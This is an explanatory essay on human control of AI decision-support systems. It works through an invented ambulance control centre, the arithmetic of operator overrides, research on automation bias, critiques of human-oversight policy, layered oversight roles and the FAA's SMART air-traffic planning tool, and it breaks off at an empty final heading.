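# Human control and escalation in AI decision support for shared operations

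## What it means for people to control an AI recommendation

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action, which takes effect only if a person accepts it. Hospitals, railways, electricity networks, air traffic services and emergency call centres use such systems. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes tools including the Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System, which monitors trains in real time and offers routing options. Some decision-support systems follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, while others use machine learning to derive their rules from past data.

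Decision support differs from automation that acts by itself because a person must accept each recommendation. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes a case where people are physically too slow to act, in electricity networks that need load balanced within milliseconds. Engineers can set limits on such equipment in advance, but nobody considers each action individually. Decision support gives a person a moment to consider, but that doesn't guarantee effective control. Effective control means being able to notice that a recommendation is wrong and change the outcome in time, which depends on much more than having an "accept" button.

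### An invented control centre

Suppose a control centre called Westbay directs ambulances across a city region. The centre and all its figures are invented. Two operating organisations, an ambulance service and a hospital group, share the control room. An operating organisation is a body that runs a service and uses the AI system (the EU's AI Act calls it a "deployer"). The ambulance service decides which crew goes to which call and where the crew takes the patient. The hospital group runs the region's four emergency hospitals and decides which patients each can receive. A single vendor, which the Act calls a "provider", supplies the AI system. Westbay is a shared operation because each organisation's actions change the other's safe choices, as when the hospital group closes a unit or the ambulance service sends six patients to one hospital.

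In an eight-hour day the system makes 1,000 recommendations about which vehicle to send, which hospital to use and whether to move a patient between sites. Twenty of them are wrong, meaning that a competent colleague who knew everything that anyone in the two organisations knew at the time would have rejected them.

Ten front-line operators, the people who act on the recommendations, divide the work equally. Each receives 100 recommendations in 480 minutes, or one every 4.8 minutes. On average, two of the 100 are wrong, so an operator who accepted them all unread would be right 98 times in 100. Checking each one for a full minute would take 100 minutes of every operator's day, on top of answering the phone and the radio.

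### What the software settles first

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. At Westbay, the software gathers call details, vehicle positions and hospital status. It analyses them to estimate what is wrong with the patient and how long each journey would take. It then ranks the possible actions and puts one at the top of the screen. The operator starts the fourth stage by pressing a key, which sends a message to the crew.

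By the time an operator sees a recommendation, the software has already narrowed the options. With three free crews and four hospitals, there are twelve possible pairings, but the screen might show only two. An operator who dislikes the first will probably take the second. If bad data led the software to discard the right pairing, the operator may never see it, and nothing on the screen will show that it was discarded.

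The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes a similar point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A recommendation rests on intermediate steps the system has already taken, and if a person accepts it mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from Wagner (2019). Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision, but they frequently followed the tool.

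However, high agreement is weaker evidence of deference than it seems. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. The EDPS interprets this figure cautiously, as a possible sign of trust and a reason to ask how independent the officers' judgement was. At Westbay, a flawless operator would accept 98% of recommendations (980 out of 1,000). The agreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish that operator from a careless one, because it does not show whether the operator disagreed in the right cases.

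The four stages list what the software does, but they are less useful for predicting how well people will work with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. A manager who knows that Westbay automates three of the four stages can use that to decide where to look for trouble, but not to estimate how many of the twenty wrong recommendations will get through.

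### Approving and supervising

In the field's common terms, a system with a human in the loop cannot proceed until a person approves, whereas a system with a human on the loop proceeds by itself while a person watches and may step in. Sharma and Pursiainen call this the crucial distinction among their modes of oversight. They assign approval to high-consequence work, such as restoring service and reconfiguring a network, and supervision to predictive maintenance and steady operation. They also describe a human-in-command mode, in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds within which the software works. One installation may run several modes at once or switch between them.

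If the operator does nothing, an AI recommendation is blocked when they are in the loop but goes ahead when they are on the loop. Neither default is safe in an ambulance service. A distracted operator in the loop leaves a patient waiting, while one on the loop may let the patient be sent to the wrong hospital.

A small change in settings can move a system from one arrangement to the other. If Westbay's vendor added a timer that sent the top recommendation to the crew after thirty seconds unless the operator objected, the screen would look almost the same and the operators would keep their job titles. But they would now be on the loop, and the software would no longer be decision support by the definition above. Habit can also weaken human control without any change to the software, through automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the lack of an alert, instead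 of checking for oneself.

So "in the loop" describes where a person stands in the sequence. It leaves open whether the person can do anything useful there.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues define effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if the person can perform that action, knows that it is needed and wants to take it. From this they derive four conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

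Causal power is the power to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used a profiling algorithm, a conventional scoring tool, to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Some evidence suggests that people notice when they lack a meaningful choice. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash,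 than participants who had one. This finding concerns perceptions and does not show whether a real choice would have prevented more crashes.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to make a decision, including what the system is doing, which interventions are available and what would follow from each. Boeing 737 MAX pilots lacked this access. The aircraft's flight-control software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots who had received little information and inadequate training struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. That software was conventional and acted by itself, so IBM's Watson for Oncology, an AI system that recommended cancer treatments, is a closer example for decision support. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would catch its mistakes, but many of the doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding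 to challenge it with confidence.

Self-control, the third condition, is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. It includes staying attentive, which some jobs make close to impossible. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind will wander. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, and it also criticised Uber for its inadequate means of detecting and limiting such distraction. The second finding matters more to anyone designing a control room, because even conscientious people can lose self-control in a badly designed job.

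People have fitting intentions when they mean to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests. Malice would violate this condition, but ordinary management targets can too. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used automated data matching, without AI, to compare tax records with the income that welfare claimants had reported, and issued debt notices where the two differed. In theory, staff had the power and understanding to override the notices, but targets rewarded volume and many employees processed them without proper review. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a milder version of this problem in experiments with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, which the EDPS also reports. Participants were no more inclined to follow a fair system than an unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests first. Good record-keeping can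 also discourage overrides. If Westbay required a written report after each one, an operator with a doubt that was hard to put into words might let the recommendation stand, a danger that Sterz and colleagues foresee. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts the four conditions and suggests that more motivating and satisfying work would make fitting intentions more likely.

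The definition affects who can be blamed, because its first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." On this view, an operator who lacked the relevant knowledge was not morally responsible for a missed error, even if the log shows that they pressed "accept". Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this directly to law, where definitions of responsibility vary.

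They also leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of power and knowledge. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a later framework with some of the same authors, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The two tests can give different results. Westbay's operators might appear to satisfy all four conditions and still miss ten of the twenty wrong recommendations. A defender of the conditions could answer that people who miss half the errors evidently lacked sufficient epistemic access, but that reply infers the condition from the result, so the condition can no longer be used to predict the result. The four conditions are better suited to diagnosing a failure than to certifying a control room in advance.

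### One recommendation, from data feed to ambulance

At 13:50 the brain scanner breaks down at the General, the nearest of Westbay's four hospitals. Doctors need a scan before they can treat a stroke. The hospital group's status feed refreshes every thirty minutes and last did so at 13:45, so the software still lists the General as open to stroke patients. At 14:05 a crew is ready to leave with a 67-year-old man who has a suspected stroke. In one of its twenty wrong recommendations that day, the system recommends the General, nine minutes away, instead of St Anne's, which is sixteen minutes away and has a working scanner.

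The easiest way to stop the recommendation is to correct the data it relies on. The General's site manager knows about the scanner at 13:50 and could close the hospital to stroke patients before the system makes the recommendation, if the feed accepts a manual entry between refreshes. During the analysis, the call-taker or the crew could correct the system's estimate of what is wrong with the patient. The estimate is right this time, but their correction would be the one that mattered on a call where the software had mistaken low blood sugar for a stroke.

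Westbay's dispatcher can correct an output, halt a process, flag a case and escalate a decision, which are all among the interventions that Gaube and colleagues list. Changing the destination to St Anne's takes a few seconds and telephoning the General takes perhaps a minute, but the dispatcher has no reason to do either unless the screen shows that the General's status is twenty minutes old. The hospital group's coordinator, across the room, could object to the destination if it appears on the coordinator's screen before the crew sets off.

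After the dispatcher accepts the recommendation, people can still stop the journey, but the later they do, the longer the patient is delayed. A paramedic who has heard about the scanner can query the message. A nurse at the General who sees the patient on the arrivals list can radio the crew to turn round. If nobody does, the crew finds out about the scanner on reaching the General and drives on to St Anne's, twelve minutes away. The patient then spends 21 minutes on the road instead of 16, and if unloading and reloading takes ten minutes, he reaches St Anne's 15 minutes later than if he had gone there directly.

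The dispatcher has causal power, is paying attention and wants the patient to do well, but does not know about the scanner. The site manager knows about it but cannot change the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues require a single person to meet all four conditions, so under their definition neither is an effective overseer. Gaube and colleagues allow oversight to be spread across people, layers and organisations, which fits a place like Westbay better, but that works only if what one person knows reaches the person who can act while there is still time. In this case, the status feed is not due to refresh until 14:15, one minute after the ambulance arrives at the General.

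## Why people miss wrong recommendations

The dispatcher who accepted the recommendation to send the stroke patient to the General could not have known that the scanner was broken. But people also accept wrong recommendations when the evidence against those recommendations is on the screen or a phone call away. This is partly due to inattention. Another reason, which matters more than one might expect, is that when a system is nearly always right, even a competent checker will be wrong most of the times they disagree with it.

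### Checking as signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a signal from background noise. At Westbay, each recommendation raises some doubt in the operator's mind. Wrong recommendations tend to raise more doubt than sound ones, but a sound recommendation can look odd and a wrong one can look ordinary. The operator rejects a recommendation when the doubt passes some threshold.

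The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound recommendations that they reject. Suppose Westbay's operators have a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 5%. They reject 12 of the day's 20 wrong recommendations and miss the other 8. They also reject 49 of the 980 sound ones, so only 12 of their 61 overrides, or about 20%, are correct. Although these operators are twelve times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a sound one, most of their overrides are mistaken because sound recommendations far outnumber wrong ones.

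The value of checking recommendations depends on how much harm each mistake does and what operators do when they have doubts. Westbay would make 20 mistakes a day instead of 57 if it accepted every recommendation, but some mistakes cause longer delays than others. In the stroke case, the wrong hospital delayed the patient by 15 minutes. If all 20 errors were like that one, catching 12 of them would save 180 minutes. If operators switched straight to St Anne's whenever they had doubts, they would add seven minutes to each of the 49 journeys that should have gone to the General, or 343 minutes in all, so the checking would do more harm than good. If they telephoned the General first, the calls would take about a minute for each of the 61 doubtful cases, or about 61 minutes in all, which is far less than the 180 minutes saved.

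Psychologists measure how well a person can tell the two kinds of recommendation apart with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For Westbay, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. d′ stays the same as long as the operators' information and skill do, so changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other.

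| Doubt needed before rejecting | False rejection rate | Catch rate | Wrong recommendations stopped (of 20) | Sound recommendations rejected (of 980) | Share of overrides that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 1% | 33% | 7 | 10 | about 40% |
| As in the example | 5% | 60% | 12 | 49 | about 20% |
| A little | 27% | 90% | 18 | 265 | about 6% |

When a manager tells operators to be more suspicious, they move down the table, catching more errors but also rejecting more sound recommendations. To catch more errors without the extra rejections, operators need a higher d′, which requires better evidence, such as a screen that shows how old each hospital's status is.

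In a day, each of the ten operators makes about six overrides, of which about one is right. Of the 94 or so recommendations they accept, fewer than one is wrong on average, and they may never hear about it, because a patient who reaches the right treatment late does not report the delay to the control room. The feedback operators do get therefore makes the system seem more reliable than their own judgment. An operator who responds by overriding less will move up the table. The share of their overrides that are correct will double, which looks like an improvement, but the catch rate will fall from 60% to 33%.

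When the system improves, operators learn even more strongly not to override it, because a larger share of their overrides are unnecessary. If the vendor cut the errors from 20 a day to 5 and operators still overrode the same proportions of wrong and correct recommendations, they would make about 53 overrides, of which only three would be correct. It would help to tell operators in advance that most of their overrides will be unnecessary and that this is a normal part of catching errors. A supervisor who treats each unnecessary override as a fault will discourage them from overriding.

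### Automation bias, hurry and long watches

Automation bias leads to omission errors, as when a dispatcher assumes that a hospital is open because the screen doesn't show that it is closed. It also leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. People can make both kinds of error without being lazy. Relying on a system that is right 98% of the time is sensible on average, but people keep relying on it in the 2% of cases when it is wrong.

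The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. At Westbay, accepting a recommendation takes one key, so making rejection slower than that will tend to lower the catch rate.

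Time pressure limits how many recommendations operators can check fully. Suppose a full one-minute check catches 90% of errors and a glance catches 30%. Operators who fully check half of the recommendations and glance at the rest will catch 60% of errors. If they only have time to fully check one in five on a busy evening, they will catch 42%, even if they are just as skilled and careful as before.

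Experiments on time pressure have produced less consistent results. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. Under the time limit, the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. They did not abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. Results from other studies are mixed, and some found that people rely on automation less when time is short.

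People also miss problems on quiet shifts because their attention fades. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review, describes controllers who sit and watch screens through shifts that regularly exceed six hours. People reliably get worse at detecting problems when work requires constant attention but little physical effort, and controllers also respond more slowly when automation handles the routine work. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, writes in allAfrica that controllers she surveyed in several countries reported complacency, overreliance and fading manual skills. Her survey concerned automation in general, and self-reports don't measure how many errors anyone missed. But none of the participants knew how their own operations already used AI, which is a difficulty for any theory of oversight.

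### The Copenhagen dispatch trial

People can also fail by ignoring a system that is right. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a machine-learning model that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Of the dispatchers, 70% were nurses and 30% were paramedics. They were told to respond to an alert by immediately sending an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle, but they could ignore it.

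Over 16 months the model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 (0.7%) were confirmed cardiac arrests that no ambulance crew had witnessed. It recognised 85.0% of them, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But because arrests are so rare, only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct. The arithmetic is the same as in the Westbay example, with the model in place of the doubtful operator.

Each time the model suspected an arrest, a random-number program determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers who saw it recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%), and those who did not recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. In the other 22 calls with an alert (about 7%), the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though the alert was correct.

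Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that better training might have helped. That is possible, but a dispatcher who has noticed that four in five alerts are false also has a reason to discount them. Had dispatchers in both groups seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. An ambulance service can decide beforehand whether that trade-off is worthwhile, but a dispatcher cannot do so during an emergency call.

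Such alerts may still be useful despite the trial's result. The trial included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those without help, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, and a trial of that size could easily miss a benefit of two or three. They also excluded false alerts from the main comparison, so the result is weak evidence of how often a bad alert misled someone.

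### Experiments with professionals and lay people

Many experiments on automation bias recruit online workers, who are paid by the task and have no stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no bias in four others. Five of the nine gave Amazon Mechanical Turk workers unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks that matched their jobs. This suggests that, in some laboratory studies, people follow wrong recommendations as much because they don't care about the task as because they defer to machines.

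But professionals miss wrong recommendations too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These results suggest that Westbay's invented catch rate of 60% may be too high.

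Chatbot errors can also mislead doctors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult the chatbot. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the course helped, but the course did not stop the flawed advice from lowering scores.

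The pathologists' results look milder, but they measure something different. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. This rate covers only cases in which an expert first reached the correct answer alone and then gave it up for the AI's wrong one. It leaves out errors the expert would have made anyway, so it does not imply that experts caught 93% of the AI's wrong answers. The AI also improved the experts' overall performance, so a hospital might reasonably want it despite the bias.

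Experience seems to help people catch wrong recommendations, but not reliably. The more experienced pathologists and radiologists relied less on the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more senior training had about 90% lower odds of automation bias, though an estimate from so few trainees reading written cases could be well off. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the general public and found that fewer than one in ten in either sample followed incorrect advice. Neither group was a sample of working professionals, and the experiment tested only commission errors.

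*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but a classifier could barely tell the notes of assisted doctors from those of unassisted ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because the doctors evidently did not adopt the chatbot's text wholesale. However, the comparison does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

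Design can also help people notice wrong recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw a reminder of the chatbot's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The rating gave them better evidence about which advice to doubt. It would help less if all the models made the same mistake, as they would if they all relied on Westbay's stale status feed.

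Errors made up half of the cases in the nudge trial and 30% of the later mammograms, but only 2% of the cases Westbay's operators see. People who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one, so operators on an ordinary shift may catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in these experiments. However, an operator at a familiar desk with a real patient has better information and stronger motives than a volunteer reading a vignette, which could help the operator catch more. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

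### When people make the result worse

A person can catch some errors and still lower the overall quality of decisions, as the 57 mistakes at Westbay showed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against people alone, and against either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

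Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks that required a choice from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), which describes most of Westbay's work. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

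Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this happens. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The hypothesis fits Westbay, where the software may be better at estimating journey times while the staff know which hospital has just lost its scanner.

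The samples included doctors, students and online workers, and the type of participant made no significant difference. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same overall pattern for generative AI in 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. This time, online workers benefited less than other participants. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, but that finding is exploratory. AI agents carried out the review, with only small checks by the researchers.

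These averages undermine the assumption that adding a person can only make a system safer, but they are a poor basis for removing the operators. The experiments vary greatly, and they mostly measure speed, accuracy or quality, whereas in a control room the few worst mistakes matter most.

### Green's objection and the reply

Governments often rely on that assumption. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents and found that they restrict "solely" automated decisions, insist on human discretion, or demand that human involvement be "meaningful". He argues that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies call for, and that because officials believe the checking works, they approve tools they would otherwise have rejected or repaired. When something goes wrong, front-line staff then take the blame instead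 of the agency that chose the tool or the vendor that sold it.

Green gives the example of a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, and responded by requiring a written list of those concerns and relying on judges' discretion. Green points out that the court both praised the score as reliable and warned that it may be wrong, so a judge cannot tell which applies to a particular defendant. He also cites evidence that judges in several US jurisdictions often override such tools to detain people whom the tools would release, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

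His alternative is institutional oversight, though he does not want to remove people from decisions. Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify it in writing, produce evidence that the proposed human check works, and get public approval. If a tool needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or drop it.

Gaube and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism by treating oversight as a layer of safety engineering. Someone has to assign it, train people for it and give them time and authority. They accept that it can fail easily, that it is sometimes beyond human ability and that a badly designed version creates an illusion of control. They also rank three goals by difficulty. The easiest is for a person to take over when the system fails, the next is to detect individual errors, and the hardest is for the person and the system together to outperform either alone. A control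 room might achieve the first but not the third. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, add that organisations can make oversight effective only by repeatedly evaluating and redesigning it, so approving a human check once on paper is not enough.

The evidence supports a weaker version of Green's first claim. Untested human checking is an unreliable safeguard, and the mammography and chatbot experiments have strengthened that case since he wrote. Green also relies on research showing that people are usually wrong when they override an algorithm, but this argument is weaker. At Westbay, 80% of overrides are incorrect even though the operators stop most of the tool's errors. When a tool is usually right, the proportion of incorrect overrides is a poor measure of whether human checking helps. This does not excuse the judges, because rare errors cannot explain why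 they treated people with the same score differently by race.

His second claim, that a human check makes officials more willing to approve flawed tools, is based on policy documents and court reasoning. The claim is plausible and fits the Wisconsin ruling well, but nobody in this literature has measured how many tools officials would have rejected without the promise of a human check.

The reply has less evidence behind it than the criticism. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework, but few experiments support their optimism. In one, a nudge improved doctors' scores on written cases. Others used tasks such as bird classification, where people already had the advantage. These experiments show that oversight can work under suitable conditions, but not that any particular control room has met those conditions. Green and his critics agree more than their tone suggests, because both would require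 the organisation to produce evidence before it counts the person at the desk as a safeguard.

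## Who decides when several organisations share an operation

In the stroke case, the site manager knew about the broken scanner and the dispatcher chose the destination, but neither had a duty to tell the other. Adding a third person would not have solved this problem. It is harder to show that human checks work when two organisations share a system, because each can assume the other is doing the checking. Someone has to settle in advance who may stop a recommendation, who has the final say in a disagreement and who must be told.

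### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer a way to write these duties down. Their framework starts with a task layer, made up of the job itself, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. Around it they place at least three layers of oversight:

- **Real-time oversight:** a person corrects or blocks a single output before it does harm.
- **Systemic oversight:** people study many outputs over days or weeks, then retrain the model, redesign the screen or change how the staff work.
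- **Compliance oversight:** people check that everyone is meeting their legal and contractual duties, and order changes if they are not.

In every layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist notices a false alarm, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and corrects the report. Meanwhile, a clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of such errors across many patients. If the pattern is bad enough, a committee can limit the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

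The layers describe roles, so one person may work in two of them. A Westbay dispatcher who sends a stroke patient to a different hospital is overseeing the system in real time. If the dispatcher also reports that the hospital's status was out of date, the report contributes to systemic oversight. Redirecting the patient avoids one wasted journey, but the dispatcher cannot make the status feed refresh more often.

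Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues to describe what an intervention needs. They also ask whether overseers who share the work coordinate, and whether the action is feasible at that moment, given the time and effort it takes.

The researchers tried out the framework by turning it into a template and filling it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. But members of the research team completed the templates, and they did not measure whether organisations that use them catch more errors. The template is a reasonable way to look for gaps, but there is no evidence yet that closing gaps this way reduces harm.

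### Roles in air traffic control

The air traffic control template covers tools that predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast aircraft paths and suggest ways to avoid collisions. Such a tool can resolve one conflict but create another, or lack information the controller has. The template assigns the oversight roles as follows.

| Role | Abilities | Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
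| Front-line controller (real-time) | Knows traffic patterns, aircraft performance, local airspace and weather | Overrides or ignores recommendations in their own sector | Prevents incidents within the sector and at its boundaries |
| Supervisor (real-time) | Knows how the systems behave and how to allocate staff | Disables faulty tools, moves workload, calls in technical teams | Spots conflicts between sectors and spreads traffic evenly |
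| Experienced controller who reviews the tool (systemic) | Combines control experience with technical training | No entry | Tests the tool, collects recurring errors and decides where to use it |
| System or safety engineer (systemic) | Understands both operations and software | No entry | Finds the causes of problems and turns them into technical specifications |
| AI developer or data scientist (systemic) | Understands the model and its logs | No entry | Studies accepted and rejected recommendations and retrains the model |
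| Compliance, audit and safety staff (compliance) | Know aviation standards and regulations | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend systems or people | Find breaches and coordinate the response |

The template is less clear about who may switch a tool off. One entry gives controllers and supervisors joint authority to disable a faulty system, while another leaves decisions to activate or deactivate systems to supervisors. The template lists unclear responsibility between these two roles as a risk. A control room that adopted the template would need to decide whether a controller who distrusts a tool can switch it off or must first find a supervisor.

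The missing entries in the systemic layer could matter more. In a real service, the developers often work for the vendor. An engineer there may discover that the model is failing but have no power to withdraw it, and the supervisor who has that power may never hear about the failure. The omission itself may mean little, because Gaube and colleagues let users skip items and deliberately left differences between the completed examples.

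### A SMART recommendation, from forecast to controller

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, began limited use of an AI planning tool around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. The tool is called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). A private company, Air Space Intelligence, supplies it and related software under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend routes and departure times.

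SMART is less directly involved in flying aircraft than the tools in the template. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet, describes it as a planning layer that runs alongside existing systems. Its purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations rather than to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Planners can use it hours, days or weeks ahead, so the people checking a recommendation usually have more time than a Westbay dispatcher, but there are also more of them.

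FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford has described a storm that moved faster than the agency's weather picture reflected, so that 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. Suppose SMART predicts a similar storm and recommends sending twelve flights to the west of it. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, sets out the path that such a recommendation would take:

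1. FAA specialists in the Washington area analyse SMART's data and forward the recommendation.
2. The Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic nationally, sends it to the facilities concerned.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to use it.
4. Controllers handle the flights and remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, calls the human operator "the decider". In this chain, at least three groups take part in the decision before a controller sees the result. Each could reasonably think that another had done the careful check. The specialists may expect local managers to catch local problems, while the managers may assume that a recommendation from the Command Center has already been thoroughly reviewed.

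The value of several reviews depends on whether the reviewers miss the same errors. If each of the three groups caught 60% of wrong recommendations, the rate invented for the Westbay example, and their mistakes were independent, only about 6% of wrong recommendations would pass all three. If all three relied on the same faulty forecast and missed the same errors, 40% would pass. Extra reviews also stop more good recommendations. If each group wrongly rejected 5% of good recommendations, independently of the others, about one good recommendation in seven would be rejected at least once.

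AI recommendations can also reach the FAA through airlines' flight plans. In October, Bedford said the FAA would use SMART to give airlines recommendations on their own schedules (CAPA, *FAA Administrator*, 2026). In December, he said the agency was validating SMART with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. An airline planner may accept a recommendation before the FAA receives the plan. Unless the plan carries a label, a local manager might not realise that there was an AI recommendation to question.

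### Results, objections and the FAA's answers

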